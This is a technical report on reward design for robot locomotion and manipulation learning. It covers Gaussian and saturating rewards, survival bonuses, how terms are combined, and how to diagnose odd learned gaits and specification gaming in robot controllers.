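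Deisenroth and colleagues print incorrect gradients for the expected cost, so anyone who implements the method should derive them afresh. The printed formulas have the same form as the two derivatives above, but with the expected cost in place of R. Taken literally, they would make the cost fall as the prediction moved away from the target. The correct derivatives of the cost are the two above with their signs reversed, where R is still the expected reward. Deisenroth's earlier thesis contains the same error, which is presumably only in the text, since the controllers learned.

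Most of the walking robots described so far learn without a predictive model, so uncertainty about what an action will do does not in itself raise their expected reward. Real variation in the outcome can raise it, including variation from the random noise that the learner adds to its actions. If the algorithm also learns how much noise to add, a Gaussian reward favours more noise while the robot is far from the target and less as it gets close.

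### Does the bell curve beat a quadratic cost?

The expected value of a quadratic cost is proportional to m² + s², so a given spread adds the same amount to the cost at any distance from the target. Deisenroth also objected that the worst predicted state dominates the total cost of a run, and that very uncertain predictions influence the policy as strongly as reliable ones, because the gradient with respect to the mean is proportional to m whatever the spread. With the Gaussian, the division by V reduces the influence of uncertain predictions.

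He then replaced the saturating cost with a quadratic one on the cart and pole and ran each learned controller 1,000 times. The controller trained on the saturating cost brought the tip of the pole within 3 cm of the target in 98.3% of runs, compared with 97.8% for the one trained on the quadratic cost. That difference is within the sampling error, and the test covers only one controller for each cost. The quadratic controller took about a second longer to settle. Deisenroth also reports that learning with the quadratic cost was often slower and seemed to get stuck more often in local optima, which are policies that no small change improves. A controller trained on the saturating cost could even have half the total quadratic cost of one trained on the quadratic cost. He concludes that the saturating cost was "not crucial but helpful".

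The width also mattered. In *Model-Based Policy Search Using Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation with Real Systems Application*, Amadio, Dalla Libera and colleagues (2021) built a variant of PILCO that replaces the normal distribution with 400 simulated runs. They compared two saturating costs on the cart and pole, repeating the whole learning process 50 times with each. In the notation used here, the wide cost had widths of 2.1 rad for the pole's angle and 0.71 m for the cart's position, and the narrow cost had widths of 0.53 rad and 0.18 m. With the cart in place and the pole hanging down, the wide curve gives a reward of 0.33 and the narrow one about 0.00000002.

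After five trials, the success rates were 82% with the wide cost and 70% with the narrow one, a difference that is not statistically significant. The quality of the movement differed more clearly. Most policies trained with the wide cost swung the pole up in a single oscillation, while none trained with the narrow cost did. Amadio and colleagues scored both sets of policies with PILCO's original cost, which has a width of 0.25 m, so training with the wide cost gave better results even when a narrow cost was used for scoring. Among the successful policies, the wide cost did not reduce precision.

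Amadio and colleagues point out that the original PILCO had no trouble with a narrow cost, and suggest that its exact gradients may explain this. The formula for R supports this explanation, because a normal distribution always has a tail that reaches the target, while 400 sampled runs may all miss it. They also tried switching off randomly chosen parts of the policy during training, which spreads out the simulated runs. With the wide cost, this significantly raised success from 82% to 100%. They reduced this randomness to zero as training progressed, because spread near the target reduces precision. They found that the randomness also stabilised the gradients, which may have contributed to the improvement.

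### How people weigh large errors

Deisenroth notes that his saturating cost resembles one that Körding and Wolpert inferred in 2004 from human aiming movements. People cannot report such a cost directly, so Körding and Wolpert controlled the skew of the errors and observed how people adjusted their aim.

How people aim when their errors are skewed can reveal which cost they are minimising. Suppose that four shots in five land 1 cm to the left of the target and the fifth lands 4 cm to the right, so the average error is zero. Someone who minimises squared error should leave their aim alone, because moving it 1 cm to the right would raise the average squared error from 4 to 5 cm². Someone with a Gaussian reward 1 cm wide should make that move, because it raises the average reward from 0.49 to 0.80. Four shots then hit the target exactly, and the fifth misses by 5 cm instead of 4, which barely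 changes its reward because the curve is nearly flat there. *Do Cost Functions for Tracking Error Generalize across Tasks* (2015) makes the same point about newer models of human movement, most of which predict that people will compensate for skewed errors, while a quadratic cost does not.

Körding and Wolpert found that the cost grew roughly with the square of small errors and much more slowly for large ones. *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning* (2017) reports roughly squared-error behaviour over a range of about 3 cm, with some evidence that people are less sensitive to larger errors. These results support a cost that flattens, but not specifically an inverted Gaussian, because other curves such as the Lorentzian also flatten. *Target Uncertainty Mediates Sensorimotor Error Correction* (2017) uses an inverted Gaussian to model people's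 aim, but as an approximation to the points they scored in the task, so it is not independent evidence for that shape.

If a robot trained with a Gaussian reward gets one step in five badly wrong, it gains more reward from perfecting the other four than from making the bad step slightly less bad. That may be sensible in an aiming task, but in walking the bad step may be the one that damages the robot.

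### Partial credit for standing still

Rudin and colleagues varied the commanded speed from episode to episode but kept the width of the speed term at 0.35 m/s. A robot that does not move has an error equal to the commanded speed, so when the command is slow, it still earns most of that term's reward.

| Commanded speed | Reward for standing still | Gain from walking perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 0.96 | 0.04 |
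| 0.3 m/s | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 1 m/s | 0.018 | 0.98 |

If the designer samples speed commands uniformly between −1 and 1 m/s, a robot that never moves earns an average of 44% of the maximum speed reward. A robot that is still learning to walk also misses the commanded speed. At a command of 0.3 m/s, walking with a speed error of 0.2 m/s earns 0.85, only 0.15 more than standing still, and a modest effort penalty can cancel that gain.

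Walking also carries a risk of falling. Suppose a fall ends the episode, the discount factor is 0.99 and the robot makes fifty decisions a second. If the robot has a probability p of falling at each step and otherwise tracks the command perfectly, its expected return is 1/(1 − 0.99(1 − p)). Standing still when the command is 0.3 m/s gives a return of 0.70/(1 − 0.99), or about 70. The two returns are equal at p = 0.0044, which is one fall every 4.6 seconds on average. A robot that falls more often than that gets a higher return by standing still. The break-even point is one fall every 1.2 seconds at 0.5 m/s, and less than a tenth of a second between falls at 1 m/s.

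A robot can therefore learn to walk when commanded to move fast but stand still when commanded to move slowly. A survival bonus, a constant reward for each time step without a fall, adds to the incentive to stand still.

The reward for standing still depends on the ratio of the commanded speed to the width. To keep that reward at or below 0.1, the width must be no more than 0.47 times the commanded speed, or 0.14 m/s for a command of 0.3 m/s. The designer could use 0.14 m/s for every command or make the width proportional to the command. A reward that rises in proportion to speed, up to the commanded speed, gives no reward for standing still, but it does not discourage going too fast.

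### Speed within a stride

Narrowing the curve creates a different problem, because a walking body does not move at a constant speed. It slows and speeds up within each stride, and a reward calculated at every time step charges for both. If the speed varies around the target as a sine wave of amplitude A, the average reward is

exp(−A²/(4w²)) · I₀(A²/(4w²))

where I₀ is a standard function, the modified Bessel function of order zero. For an amplitude equal to the width, this is 0.79, and for twice the width it is 0.47. For small amplitudes, the loss is about A²/(4w²), the same as for a steady error of 0.71A.

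With the running example's speed term, a robot that averages the target 1 m/s but varies by 0.35 m/s either way earns 0.79, while one that shuffles at a steady 0.8 m/s earns 0.85. The reward therefore favours gliding or shuffling over a stride with large changes of speed. A quadratic penalty has the same bias because it also penalises every momentary error.

A Gaussian reward favours steady speed near the target but variable speed far from it, the same reversal that occurs with uncertain outcomes. Suppose the command is 1 m/s and the robot can only average 0.3 m/s. Moving steadily earns 0.14, while standing still half the time and moving at 0.6 m/s the other half earns 0.27. A slow beginner therefore earns more by lurching, although smooth movement will earn more once it walks competently. A quadratic penalty would favour smooth movement at both stages.

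The next table shows how the choice of width trades standing still against natural variation, for a command of 0.3 m/s.

| What the robot does | Width 0.35 m/s | Width 0.14 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Moves steadily at 0.3 m/s | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Averages 0.3 m/s, varying by 0.1 m/s either way | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Averages 0.3 m/s, varying by 0.2 m/s either way | 0.92 | 0.64 |

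The designer can avoid much of this trade-off by applying the Gaussian to the average speed over the last stride instead of the speed at each moment. Regular variation in speed then does not lower the reward, and a standing robot still receives only 0.10 from the narrow curve. The averaging period does not have to match the stride exactly. Averaging over one and a half strides reduces a variation with an amplitude of 0.35 m/s to about 0.07 m/s, and averaging over half a stride reduces it to 0.22 m/s.

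Averaging also has drawbacks. The reward depends on the recent past, so the policy may receive different rewards for identical observations unless the designer adds the average speed to them. A natural stride also gets the same reward as any other motion that covers the same distance in the same time. At a command of 0.3 m/s, a robot would get the maximum reward even if it stood still for half of each stride and lunged at 0.6 m/s for the other half.

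## Adding terms, multiplying terms and paying for survival

The two-legged robot has one bell curve for torso height and another for forward speed, and the designer has to combine them into a single reward. The maximum is 2 if the terms are added and 1 if they are multiplied. Tassa and colleagues kept the terms in their suite between 0 and 1 so that averages and products would both stay in that range. A robot that meets one target but misses the other by a wide margin gets about 1 from the sum and about 0 from the product.

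| What the robot does | Sum (maximum 2) | Product (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Walks, torso at 1.2 m, 1 m/s | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Walks in a crouch, torso at 1.0 m, 1 m/s | 1.61 | 0.61 |
| Stands still, torso at 1.2 m | 1.018 | 0.018 |
| Lurches forward, torso at 0.8 m, 0.6 m/s | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Lies on the ground, torso at 0.2 m | 0.018 | 0.00000007 |

Adding the two terms lets a good score on one make up for a bad score on the other, so a robot that stands still collects just over half the maximum reward, compared with less than 2% when the terms are multiplied.

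Walking perfectly scores 0.98 more than standing still with either method, but a robot that is just starting to learn cannot walk perfectly. Its first attempts will look more like the lurch in the table. Under the sum, such a lurch lowers a standing robot's reward from 1.02 to 0.66, so standing can become a local optimum. Under the product, it raises the reward from 0.02 to 0.07.

But that gain is small, and an effort penalty of 0.1 per time step would cancel it. Early in learning, the product rewards improvement very little, because each term scales down the slope of the other. A motionless robot that straightens up from 1.0 m to 1.1 m gains 0.28 under the sum but only 0.005 under the product.

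Close to both targets, the choice hardly matters. With height error e₁ and width w₁, and speed error e₂ and width w₂,

sum ≈ 2 − e₁²/(2w₁²) − e₂²/(2w₂²)

product ≈ 1 − e₁²/(2w₁²) − e₂²/(2w₂²)

The two differ only by a constant, so a well-trained robot faces the same trade-offs under both.

The choice matters again if the robot cannot meet both targets. Suppose its motors are so weak that its height error and speed error, each measured in widths, always add up to 3. Under the sum, splitting the error equally earns 0.65, while meeting one target exactly and ignoring the other earns 1.01, so the robot does better by giving up on one target. Under the product, the equal split earns 0.105 and the one-sided solution 0.011, so it does better by compromising. If the errors add up to only one width, compromising earns more under both.

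### Weights and widths

In a sum, the designer can make height more important by doubling its term. In a product, doubling the term only doubles the whole reward, so the designer has to narrow the height curve instead.

A product of Gaussians is also a single exponential of the sum of all the squared errors. *InterMimic* (2025), which trains simulated people to handle objects, uses a reward of this form with eleven weighted errors. A product of that many factors becomes small quickly. If all eleven are 0.9, the reward is 0.31, and if all are 0.61, it is 0.004. The Gaussians therefore have to be wide, at least early in training.

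Weighted sums are more common, but they take a lot of tuning. *AMOR* (2025) trains one policy across many weightings, with the weights as an input, so the designer can adjust them after training. El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, argue that linear sums give brittle results. They let designers write their priorities as a logical formula, which combines the objectives non-linearly. They report up to 500% better sample efficiency than Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm, but their method also uses a new learning algorithm, so the gain can't be attributed to the formula alone.

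A compromise for the two-legged robot would be to multiply the height term by 0.2 + 0.8 × the speed term. Straightening up from 1.0 m to 1.1 m without moving then gains 0.06 instead of 0.005. Standing still earns only 0.21 of a possible 1, but the lurch earns 0.08, so a standing robot again loses reward when it first tries to walk.

### Why a robot may learn to fall

Many walking tasks end the episode when the robot falls. This makes the sign of the reward important. Suppose that a beginner pays a cost of 1 at every time step and that the discount factor is 0.99. A full episode of 1,000 steps costs about 100, while falling after 20 steps costs

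(1 − 0.99²⁰)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 18

Early in training, the agent gets the smallest total penalty by falling. Staying upright would give a smaller one only if the agent kept its average penalty below about 0.18 per step, which it has not yet learned to do.

Adding a constant to the reward can change which policy is best only if episodes vary in length. Tassa and colleagues avoid this in their walking tasks by not ending an episode when the robot falls, so a fallen robot keeps collecting low rewards until time runs out.

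In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) say they used a bounded curve to avoid giving the robot an incentive to fall. They trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in six-second episodes. An episode ended early, with a penalty of 1, if the robot's body hit the ground or a joint exceeded its limits. If the penalty for speed errors were unbounded, the large errors early in training would make falling the better strategy.

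Their settings show how strong the incentive could be. Their discount factor and its half-life imply 100 time steps a second. If the penalty were 10 times the speed error, integrated over time, a constant error of 1 m/s would add up to a penalty of about 43 over a full episode, compared with 1 for a fall.

Hwangbo and colleagues instead passed the error x through a logistic curve:

K(x) = −1/(eˣ + 2 + e⁻ˣ)

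This is −0.25 when the error is zero and approaches 0 as the error grows. They note that a Gaussian or another bell-shaped curve would work equally well.

The printed formulas contain a sign error. Hwangbo and colleagues call the speed terms costs but multiply K by negative coefficients, which makes these terms positive and largest on target. A learner minimising them would avoid the commanded speed. They would work as rewards, but they can't be added as printed to the torque and joint-speed terms, which are positive costs. The formulas for a second task, getting up after a fall, use positive coefficients with K, which is correct for a cost. The mistake is presumably only in the text, since the robot learned to walk.

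With the sign corrected, the tracking cost is never above zero, so poor tracking alone cannot make a fall worthwhile. (The text says the cost is bounded *below* by zero, which is true of the reward, not the cost.) The penalties for torque, joint speed and slipping feet could still make the total cost positive.

Hwangbo and colleagues also found that those penalties led to unnatural movement when weak and to standing still when strong. They therefore began training with the penalties at 0.3 of their final strength and raised this factor, k, at every update by the rule k ← k^0.997, so that k reaches 0.41 after 100 updates and 0.94 after 1,000. The robot could then learn to follow commands before the penalties on its movement became large.

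### What a survival bonus does

Designers can also reward the robot for staying upright or penalize it for falling. *HuMBLE* (2026) gives a humanoid a constant reward at each time step to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive. *MPC-Injection* (2026) includes a termination penalty with a weight of −10 in a reward for a four-legged robot.

These two methods are closely related. If a robot receives a bonus b at each step and falls after T steps, its discounted total from the bonus is

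b/(1 − γ) − γᵀ · b/(1 − γ)

The first part is the same for every policy, and the second is a penalty of b/(1 − γ) that the robot receives when it falls. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step is therefore equivalent to a penalty of 100, and a penalty of 10 is equivalent to a bonus of 0.1 per step.

A survival bonus favours whichever behaviour is less likely to end in a fall, which early in training is usually standing. If neither standing nor walking risks a fall, the bonus favours neither. The height term in the running example's sum works in much the same way, because it gives 1 per step to any robot that stays at full height. At fifty decisions a second, a robot that walks perfectly but falls every two seconds on average earns no more from the sum than one that stands still. Under the product, the break-even time between falls is less than a tenth of a second.

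The penalty should apply only to falls, not to episodes that end because time runs out. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) tested this in *Learning to Locomote*, using simulated robots in episodes limited to 1,000 steps. When time ran out, they had the learner add its estimate of future reward, as if the episode had continued. This significantly improved the results, particularly for a four-legged robot and the cheetah, which often reached the time limit.

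Discounting can also make a robot wait. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a robot gets its main reward at the end of the episode for reaching a target, but it receives penalties throughout, and these are larger while it walks. Delaying the walk by 200 time steps at a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the discounted penalties for walking by 87%, without reducing the final reward if the robot still arrives on time. The designers added a penalty for stalling.

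### Is a survival bonus necessary?

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, found that survival bonuses interfered with training. One of their test tasks gave a simulated humanoid 5 points for every step without a fall. A humanoid that stood still for 1,000 steps would collect 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for effort, and could get slightly more by falling forward at the very end. Earlier researchers had used scores of 2,500 and 5,280 as thresholds for success. Mania and colleagues considered these meaningless as measures of walking and used 6,000 instead.

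Mania and colleagues' learner randomly changes all the policy's parameters, runs whole episodes with that change and with its opposite, and shifts the parameters towards whichever scored higher. With the survival bonus, it found policies that stood still for the full 1,000 steps. The team therefore subtracted the bonus during training but kept it when scoring the finished policies. Their best humanoid policies then averaged more than 11,500 points, though some training runs produced odd gaits such as hopping on one leg.

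Reda and colleagues came to a different conclusion. They trained a planar two-legged walker ten times with each of three bonuses, 0, 1 and 5 per step, and left the bonus out when testing.

| Bonus per step | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | The walker falls forward |
| 1 | Clearly the highest test reward |
| 5 | The walker balances but never steps forward |

They concluded that the bonus was necessary, because without it the walker had too much difficulty discovering a basic gait.

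Both papers report that a bonus of 5 points per step can produce a robot that stands still. Their results differ for a bonus of zero, plausibly because they used different learners. Mania and colleagues used policies with no randomness in their actions, so a robot that had found a stable stance stayed in it. Reda and colleagues used TD3, which adds noise to every action during training and so keeps disturbing a standing robot. Mania and colleagues suspected that the bonuses were there to help learners with random actions.

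The learners also counted rewards over different periods. The random search compared total scores over whole episodes, so a fall at the start could lose up to 5,000 points in bonuses. TD3 used a discount factor of 0.99, so with a bonus of 1 per step, a fall could lose at most 100 discounted points. The robots, simulators and other reward terms also differed, so these figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the right size for a bonus depends on the learner.

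Random search with a bonus of zero also did not work equally well on every robot. Over 100 random seeds, it succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% of the time on the two-legged walker, the robot most like the one Reda and colleagues used. Mania and colleagues did not test whether a small bonus would have helped.

The way a policy controls the motors also affects whether it learns to stand still. Many walking policies output target joint angles, and a simple controller moves the joints toward them. Reda and colleagues found that this made standing still a more common local optimum, because a policy can hold a pose and collect the bonus by always outputting the same angles. They reduced the problem by first training from more varied starting poses. Hwangbo and colleagues saw the same property as an advantage, because their policy could already stand when training began,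 whereas one that set torques directly would have fallen often at first.

### The robot arm that would not stack

An arm can get stuck in the same way, even though it cannot fall. In the Lego task of Popov and colleagues, the arm received a reward of 0.125 at each time step when its fingers were near the first brick, 0.25 when it held that brick above the table and 1 when the brick was stacked on the second. The arm did not learn to stack from these staged rewards alone, so the designers added smooth rewards, one of which rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm carried the first brick towards the second.

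While designing these rewards, Popov and colleagues found that the arm grasped the brick but did not stack it, because stacking would have interrupted the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

An arm that stacks reliably gains more reward by stacking than it loses during the short interruption. Suppose that 120 steps remain, that stacking takes 20 steps without reward, and that a failed attempt earns nothing more. Ignoring discounting, holding on to the brick earns 30, and attempting to stack it earns 100 times the probability of success. An arm that succeeds less than 30% of the time therefore does better by holding on. It can only become reliable by practising, which lowers its expected reward until its success rate passes 30%.

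The smooth reward makes the second brick easier to find, but it also raises the reward for waiting. An arm that holds the first brick at the stacking position earns close to 0.5 per step, so in this example, stacking has a higher expected reward than waiting only if it succeeds more than 60% of the time.

Popov and colleagues gave the arm practice at stacking without adding a new reward by starting some episodes with the brick already in the gripper. Some arms then learned the full task from just the rewards for grasping and stacking, but arms trained with only the stacking reward still learned nothing.

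### What a 2026 humanoid earns by standing still

Current reward functions still give a robot considerable reward for doing nothing. *CoRe-MoE* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid to walk and run over varied terrain with a sum of about thirty terms. The largest positive weights are 3 for being alive, 2 for tracking the commanded velocity and 2 for tracking the commanded turning rate. A "don't wait" term subtracts 0.5 if the robot barely moves when commanded to move.

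Suppose that the command is to walk straight ahead at 1 m/s and that the robot stands still. Its turning rate is correct, so it gets the full 2 points for that. The velocity term is 2 · exp(−error²/σ²), but Huang and colleagues do not give σ. *Bridge the Gap* (2025) uses 0.25 for σ² in the same formula, as did Rudin and colleagues. With that value, the robot earns

3 + 2 − 0.5 + 2 · exp(−1/0.25) ≈ 4.54

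A robot that walks perfectly earns 7 from the same terms, so standing still earns 65% of the maximum. If σ² were 1, standing still would earn 5.24, or 75%.

The next table shows how changes to the reward would affect this comparison. The last column gives the average time between falls at which an otherwise perfect walker gets only as much reward as a robot that stands still. As before, the discount factor is 0.99 and the robot makes fifty decisions a second.

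| Main terms | Standing still | Walking perfectly | Break-even time between falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 4.54 | 7 | 3.6 s |
| Without the "don't wait" penalty | 5.04 | 7 | 5.1 s |
| Without the reward for being alive | 1.54 | 4 | 1.2 s |
| Both tracking terms multiplied together, with a weight of 4 | 2.57 | 7 | 1.2 s |

The "don't wait" penalty helps, but a robot can avoid it by creeping forward just above the speed threshold. Removing the reward for being alive makes walking worth a much greater risk of falling, but the many penalties are then more likely to make the total reward negative, in which case falling becomes attractive. Multiplying the tracking terms has a similar effect on the break-even time and keeps the reward for being alive, but a robot with a large speed error would then learn little about turning.

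These calculations leave out the smaller terms, most of which penalise things like joint torques, sudden movements and sliding feet. A moving robot incurs more of these penalties, so including them would mostly favour standing still.

The humanoid still learned to walk, and reached its target in 99.1% of trials on flat ground. This is probably partly because, in the first stage of training, Huang and colleagues also rewarded it for moving like recorded human walking and running. In the second stage, they dropped this reward and introduced difficult terrain, but they froze the walking policy and trained a second one only to adjust its actions, so the robot did not have to discover walking from a standstill.

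## Why learners arrive at unexpected gaits and postures

When a two-legged robot hops instead of walking, its designer has to decide whether to change the reward or the training. Comparing the scores of the intended walk and the learned hop under the same written reward is a better guide than the training log. The log is little help because a rising curve shows only that the reward has increased.

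If the intended and learned behaviours score about the same, the reward does not distinguish between them. If the learned behaviour scores higher, the designer has usually measured something other than what they meant. If it scores lower, a better policy exists, but the learner has not found it.

The example used throughout this report can produce all three results. Suppose the designer sums the height and speed terms, and a natural walk averages 1 m/s but speeds up and slows down by 0.35 m/s within each stride. The reward for this walk is then 1.79 per time step.

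| Learned behaviour | Reward per step | Compared with the walk | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hops on one leg, torso between 1.15 and 1.25 m, speed as in the walk | 1.78 | about equal | No term refers to the legs |
| Shuffles upright at a steady 0.8 m/s | 1.85 | higher | The term measures speed at each moment, but the designer meant average speed |
| Stands still | 1.02 | lower | The learner has not found walking |

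In lecture slides from Stanford, Andrew Ng gives a similar procedure for a learned helicopter controller that flies badly. If it flies well in simulation but not in reality, the fault is in the simulator. Otherwise, the engineer uses the cost function to compare the controller with a human pilot. A lower cost for the pilot points to the learning algorithm, and an equal or higher cost points to the cost function. Equal and higher costs are worth separating because they need different repairs. If the costs are equal, the function needs an extra term. If the pilot's cost is higher, the function favours the wrong behaviour and needs a different measurement or formula.

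### Running the test

The designer needs an example of the intended behaviour to score. The obvious choice is a demonstration, though it may not include every quantity in the reward. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) used 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd. They fitted the dog's movements to a four-legged robot and calculated the joint angles and velocities. A designer could score height and speed on such a recording, but not a torque penalty, because a dog has no motors. The robot's motors may also be too weak to reproduce the motion.

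A hand-built controller or an earlier policy avoids these problems because it runs on the same robot. The earlier policy may have been trained with a different reward, or with the same setup and a different *random seed*, the number that determines a training run's random choices.

The total rewards of two behaviours are comparable only if both are scored with the same reward formula, starting positions and discount factor. The two totals for Bora's humanoid came from different formulas, so they do not show whether the original reward favoured the twisted waist. Testing that would require scoring the corrected policy again without the waist term.

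Small differences in return also take many episodes to detect. If returns vary from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 10% of their mean, a 3% difference exceeds two standard errors only after about 90 episodes of each behaviour. Scoring both behaviours with and without the random noise that the learner adds to its actions also helps, because a cautious shuffle may earn more than a walk with the noise on and less with it off.

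If a reference example of the intended behaviour scores higher than the learned policy, this proves that the learner missed something better. A lower score does not prove that the reward favours the learned behaviour, because the reference may just be clumsy. To find out, the designer can continue training from the reference under the written reward. Suppose the reference walks and the learned policy hops. If the walk improves until it outscores the hop, the first learner was stuck. If the walk turns into a hop, the reward probably favours hopping.

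### Equal scores: what the target leaves free

A reward with a target height and a target speed specifies two numbers. The planar walker that Tassa and colleagues built has 18 state variables: nine positions and angles, and their rates of change. Physics links these variables over time, but the reward does not directly constrain most of them.

Even one leg leaves a good deal of freedom. Take a thigh and a shin that are each 0.5 m long, and suppose that the hip should be 0.9 m above the ankle. If the thigh leans at an angle a from the vertical and the shin at an angle b, the condition is

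0.5 cos a + 0.5 cos b = 0.9

The thigh and shin can both lean by 26°, or the thigh can be vertical while the shin leans by 37°, with a continuous range of solutions in between. The cosine is the same for positive and negative angles, so the knee can bend backwards as well as forwards. The other leg does not appear in the equation, so the robot can let it trail, hold it up or swing it about.

Tassa and colleagues note that the suite's humanoid, which has 21 joints, can solve its tasks by running backwards or sideways, since the tasks specify a horizontal speed and the humanoid observes the world relative to its own body. They did not consider this a defect, because they wanted a benchmark for studying local optima. The same reward would be incomplete for someone who wants a robot to walk facing forwards.

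A reachable target speed also leaves more gaits tied for the highest reward than a reward that keeps rising with speed does. Walking, hopping and skipping can all reach 1 m/s, and a robot that does so gains no further reward by changing its gait. If the reward kept rising, the fastest gait would eventually earn the most, although it might not be the one the designer intended.

In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) trained a humanoid with 21 motorised joints. They rewarded it mainly for forward speed, with a bonus for not falling and small penalties for effort and for leaving the centre of the track. They write that a learner with such a body is prone to exploit "redundancies in the task specification", where different movements earn the same reward, to get stuck in local optima, or both. They found the resulting movements entertaining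 but unsatisfactory to look at.

Comparing training runs that differed only in their random seed helped to tell whether an odd gait was a local optimum or an alternative solution. Some odd gaits came with slower learning or a lower final score, which suggested a local optimum. Others scored as well as the gaits from other runs, which suggested an alternative solution. This method uses the best run as the reference, so it needs no demonstration, but it would miss a fault that every run shares.

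Behaviour varied much less in the simpler bodies. Heess and colleagues also trained a planar walker with six motors, and it learned similar skills from seed to seed. This fits the idea that a body with fewer joints has fewer ways of moving that earn equal reward. But the walker's reward also penalised torso heights and angles outside a permitted range, and its body could not turn or fall sideways, so the number of joints was not the only difference.

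Heess and colleagues suggest that varied terrain can break some of these ties, because two gaits that do equally well on a flat floor may perform very differently on hurdles and gaps. In their tests, walkers trained on hurdles sometimes coped better with changes in friction, slope and motor strength than walkers trained on the flat. This is evidence that varied terrain makes gaits sturdier, but not that it makes them more natural, and the humanoid still learned some odd-looking movements on difficult terrain.

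### A robot that vibrates its way forward

Escontrela and colleagues trained a simulated quadruped to follow commands for speed and turning rate, using a reward with only two tracking terms. It learned to move by vibrating its legs at high speed, with large torques and hard impacts on the ground. For comparison, they trained another policy on a version of Rudin and colleagues' reward, which adds thirteen terms for the style of movement.

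The table gives average speeds and energy use. Energy use is the motors' mechanical power divided by the robot's weight and speed.

| Commanded speed | Speed, vibrating | Speed, with style terms | Energy, vibrating | Energy, with style terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 0.42 | 0.41 | 14.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.82 | 0.88 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| 1.2 m/s | 1.22 | 1.28 | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| 1.6 m/s | 1.61 | 1.67 | 5.2 | 1.4 |

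The reward for speed was exp(−|e|), where e is the speed error. Based on average speeds alone, the vibrating robot earns 0.98 out of a possible 1, and the robot with the style terms earns 0.94. With the running example's Gaussian, both would earn at least 0.98. The two behaviours therefore earn almost the same speed reward, even though their energy use differs by a factor of four to nine.

Multiplying the energy figures by speed gives the power used. The vibrating robot's power rises by only about 40% while its speed almost quadruples, so most of the power apparently goes into the shaking, whatever the commanded speed. With the style terms, power rises roughly in proportion to speed.

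The reward may have slightly favoured vibration, which could explain the vibrating robot's small advantage. The curve exp(−|e|) has a sharp corner at the target, so even small changes of speed within a stride reduce the reward. A variation of 0.1 m/s either way reduces it by about 6%, compared with 2% under the running example's speed term. Very short, rapid steps probably keep the body's speed more constant and allow quicker corrections. This is a guess, because Escontrela and colleagues do not report how much the speed varies within a stride.

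Longer training is unlikely to help in such a case. A learner already earning the maximum of a flat reward gets no more by moving towards a calmer gait, and if vibration does track the command better, more training will only refine it. The designer has to add something that distinguishes vibration from a calmer gait, such as an energy penalty or a comparison with recorded motion.

Learners also develop unintended behaviour in manipulation tasks. While designing the rewards for their Lego task, Popov and colleagues found that the arm sometimes learned a grasp that was unsuitable for stacking. The reaching and grasping terms rewarded that grasp as much as a suitable one.

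Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, retells a similar story from a researcher's talk about a simulated hand that had to hammer in a nail. The reward depended on how far the nail went in, and the hand punched the nail in without using the hammer. The researchers then added a reward for picking up the hammer, and the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail. Irpan heard the story second-hand and had not seen a video of the behaviour.

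### Higher scores: measuring the wrong thing

Unwanted behaviour can earn more reward than the intended behaviour, as in a boat-racing game that Irpan describes. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race, but the game gave points for passing checkpoints and collecting power-ups. The learned policy collected power-ups over and over, which earned more points than finishing.

In control tasks, the error often lies in where or how the designer takes a measurement. For example, according to Irpan, the arm that flipped its Lego brick had a reward that depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. Turning the brick upside down raised that face by the brick's full height without lifting the brick.

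Measuring the height of the brick's centre would stop the arm from earning the reward just by flipping the brick, since the centre is about equally high with either face down. But if the arm stood a long brick on its end, the centre would still rise by half the difference between the brick's length and its height. Measuring the brick's lowest point is safer, because that point stays at table level however the brick lies on the table. Even then, the arm could earn the reward briefly by throwing the brick, or for longer by propping it on the other brick.

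The published reward requires the first brick to be at least 3 cm above the table. Popov and colleagues note that this is possible only if the arm is holding the brick. A similar assumption failed in the earlier version. Before training, a designer can test such an assumption by listing other ways to satisfy the formula, or by moving the object around in the simulator and watching the reward.

The flipped brick also shows that the test's result depends on which reward terms the designer scores. Under the grasping term alone, flipping earns about as much as lifting, and earns it sooner. Under the full reward, which is largest for a finished stack, a competent stacker earns far more than an arm that keeps flipping bricks. By that standard, the bad measurement has led the flipping arm into a local optimum.

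### What the diving robot would have scored

The quadruped that dived onto its head raises the same difficulty. Smith and colleagues stopped the dive by measuring speed along the ground instead of along the body. This shows that the original measurement caused the dive, but not that diving would have earned more reward than walking over a whole episode.

Apart from the turning penalty, their published reward is 1 when the forward speed v is between the target speed vₜ and twice that speed. Below the target it is

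r = 1 − (vₜ − v)/(2vₜ)

until it reaches 0 at a speed of −vₜ. (The printed formula drops suddenly to 0.5 just above twice the target speed, while the text describes a linear decrease to 0, so anyone who copies it should correct that part.)

A robot that stands still therefore earns 0.5 per step. Suppose a dive earns the full reward of 1 per step for 0.4 seconds (eight steps), and the episode then ends because the body has tilted by more than 30°, as it does in the final set-up. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return is about 8 for the dive, 50 for standing still indefinitely, and 100 for walking at the target speed.

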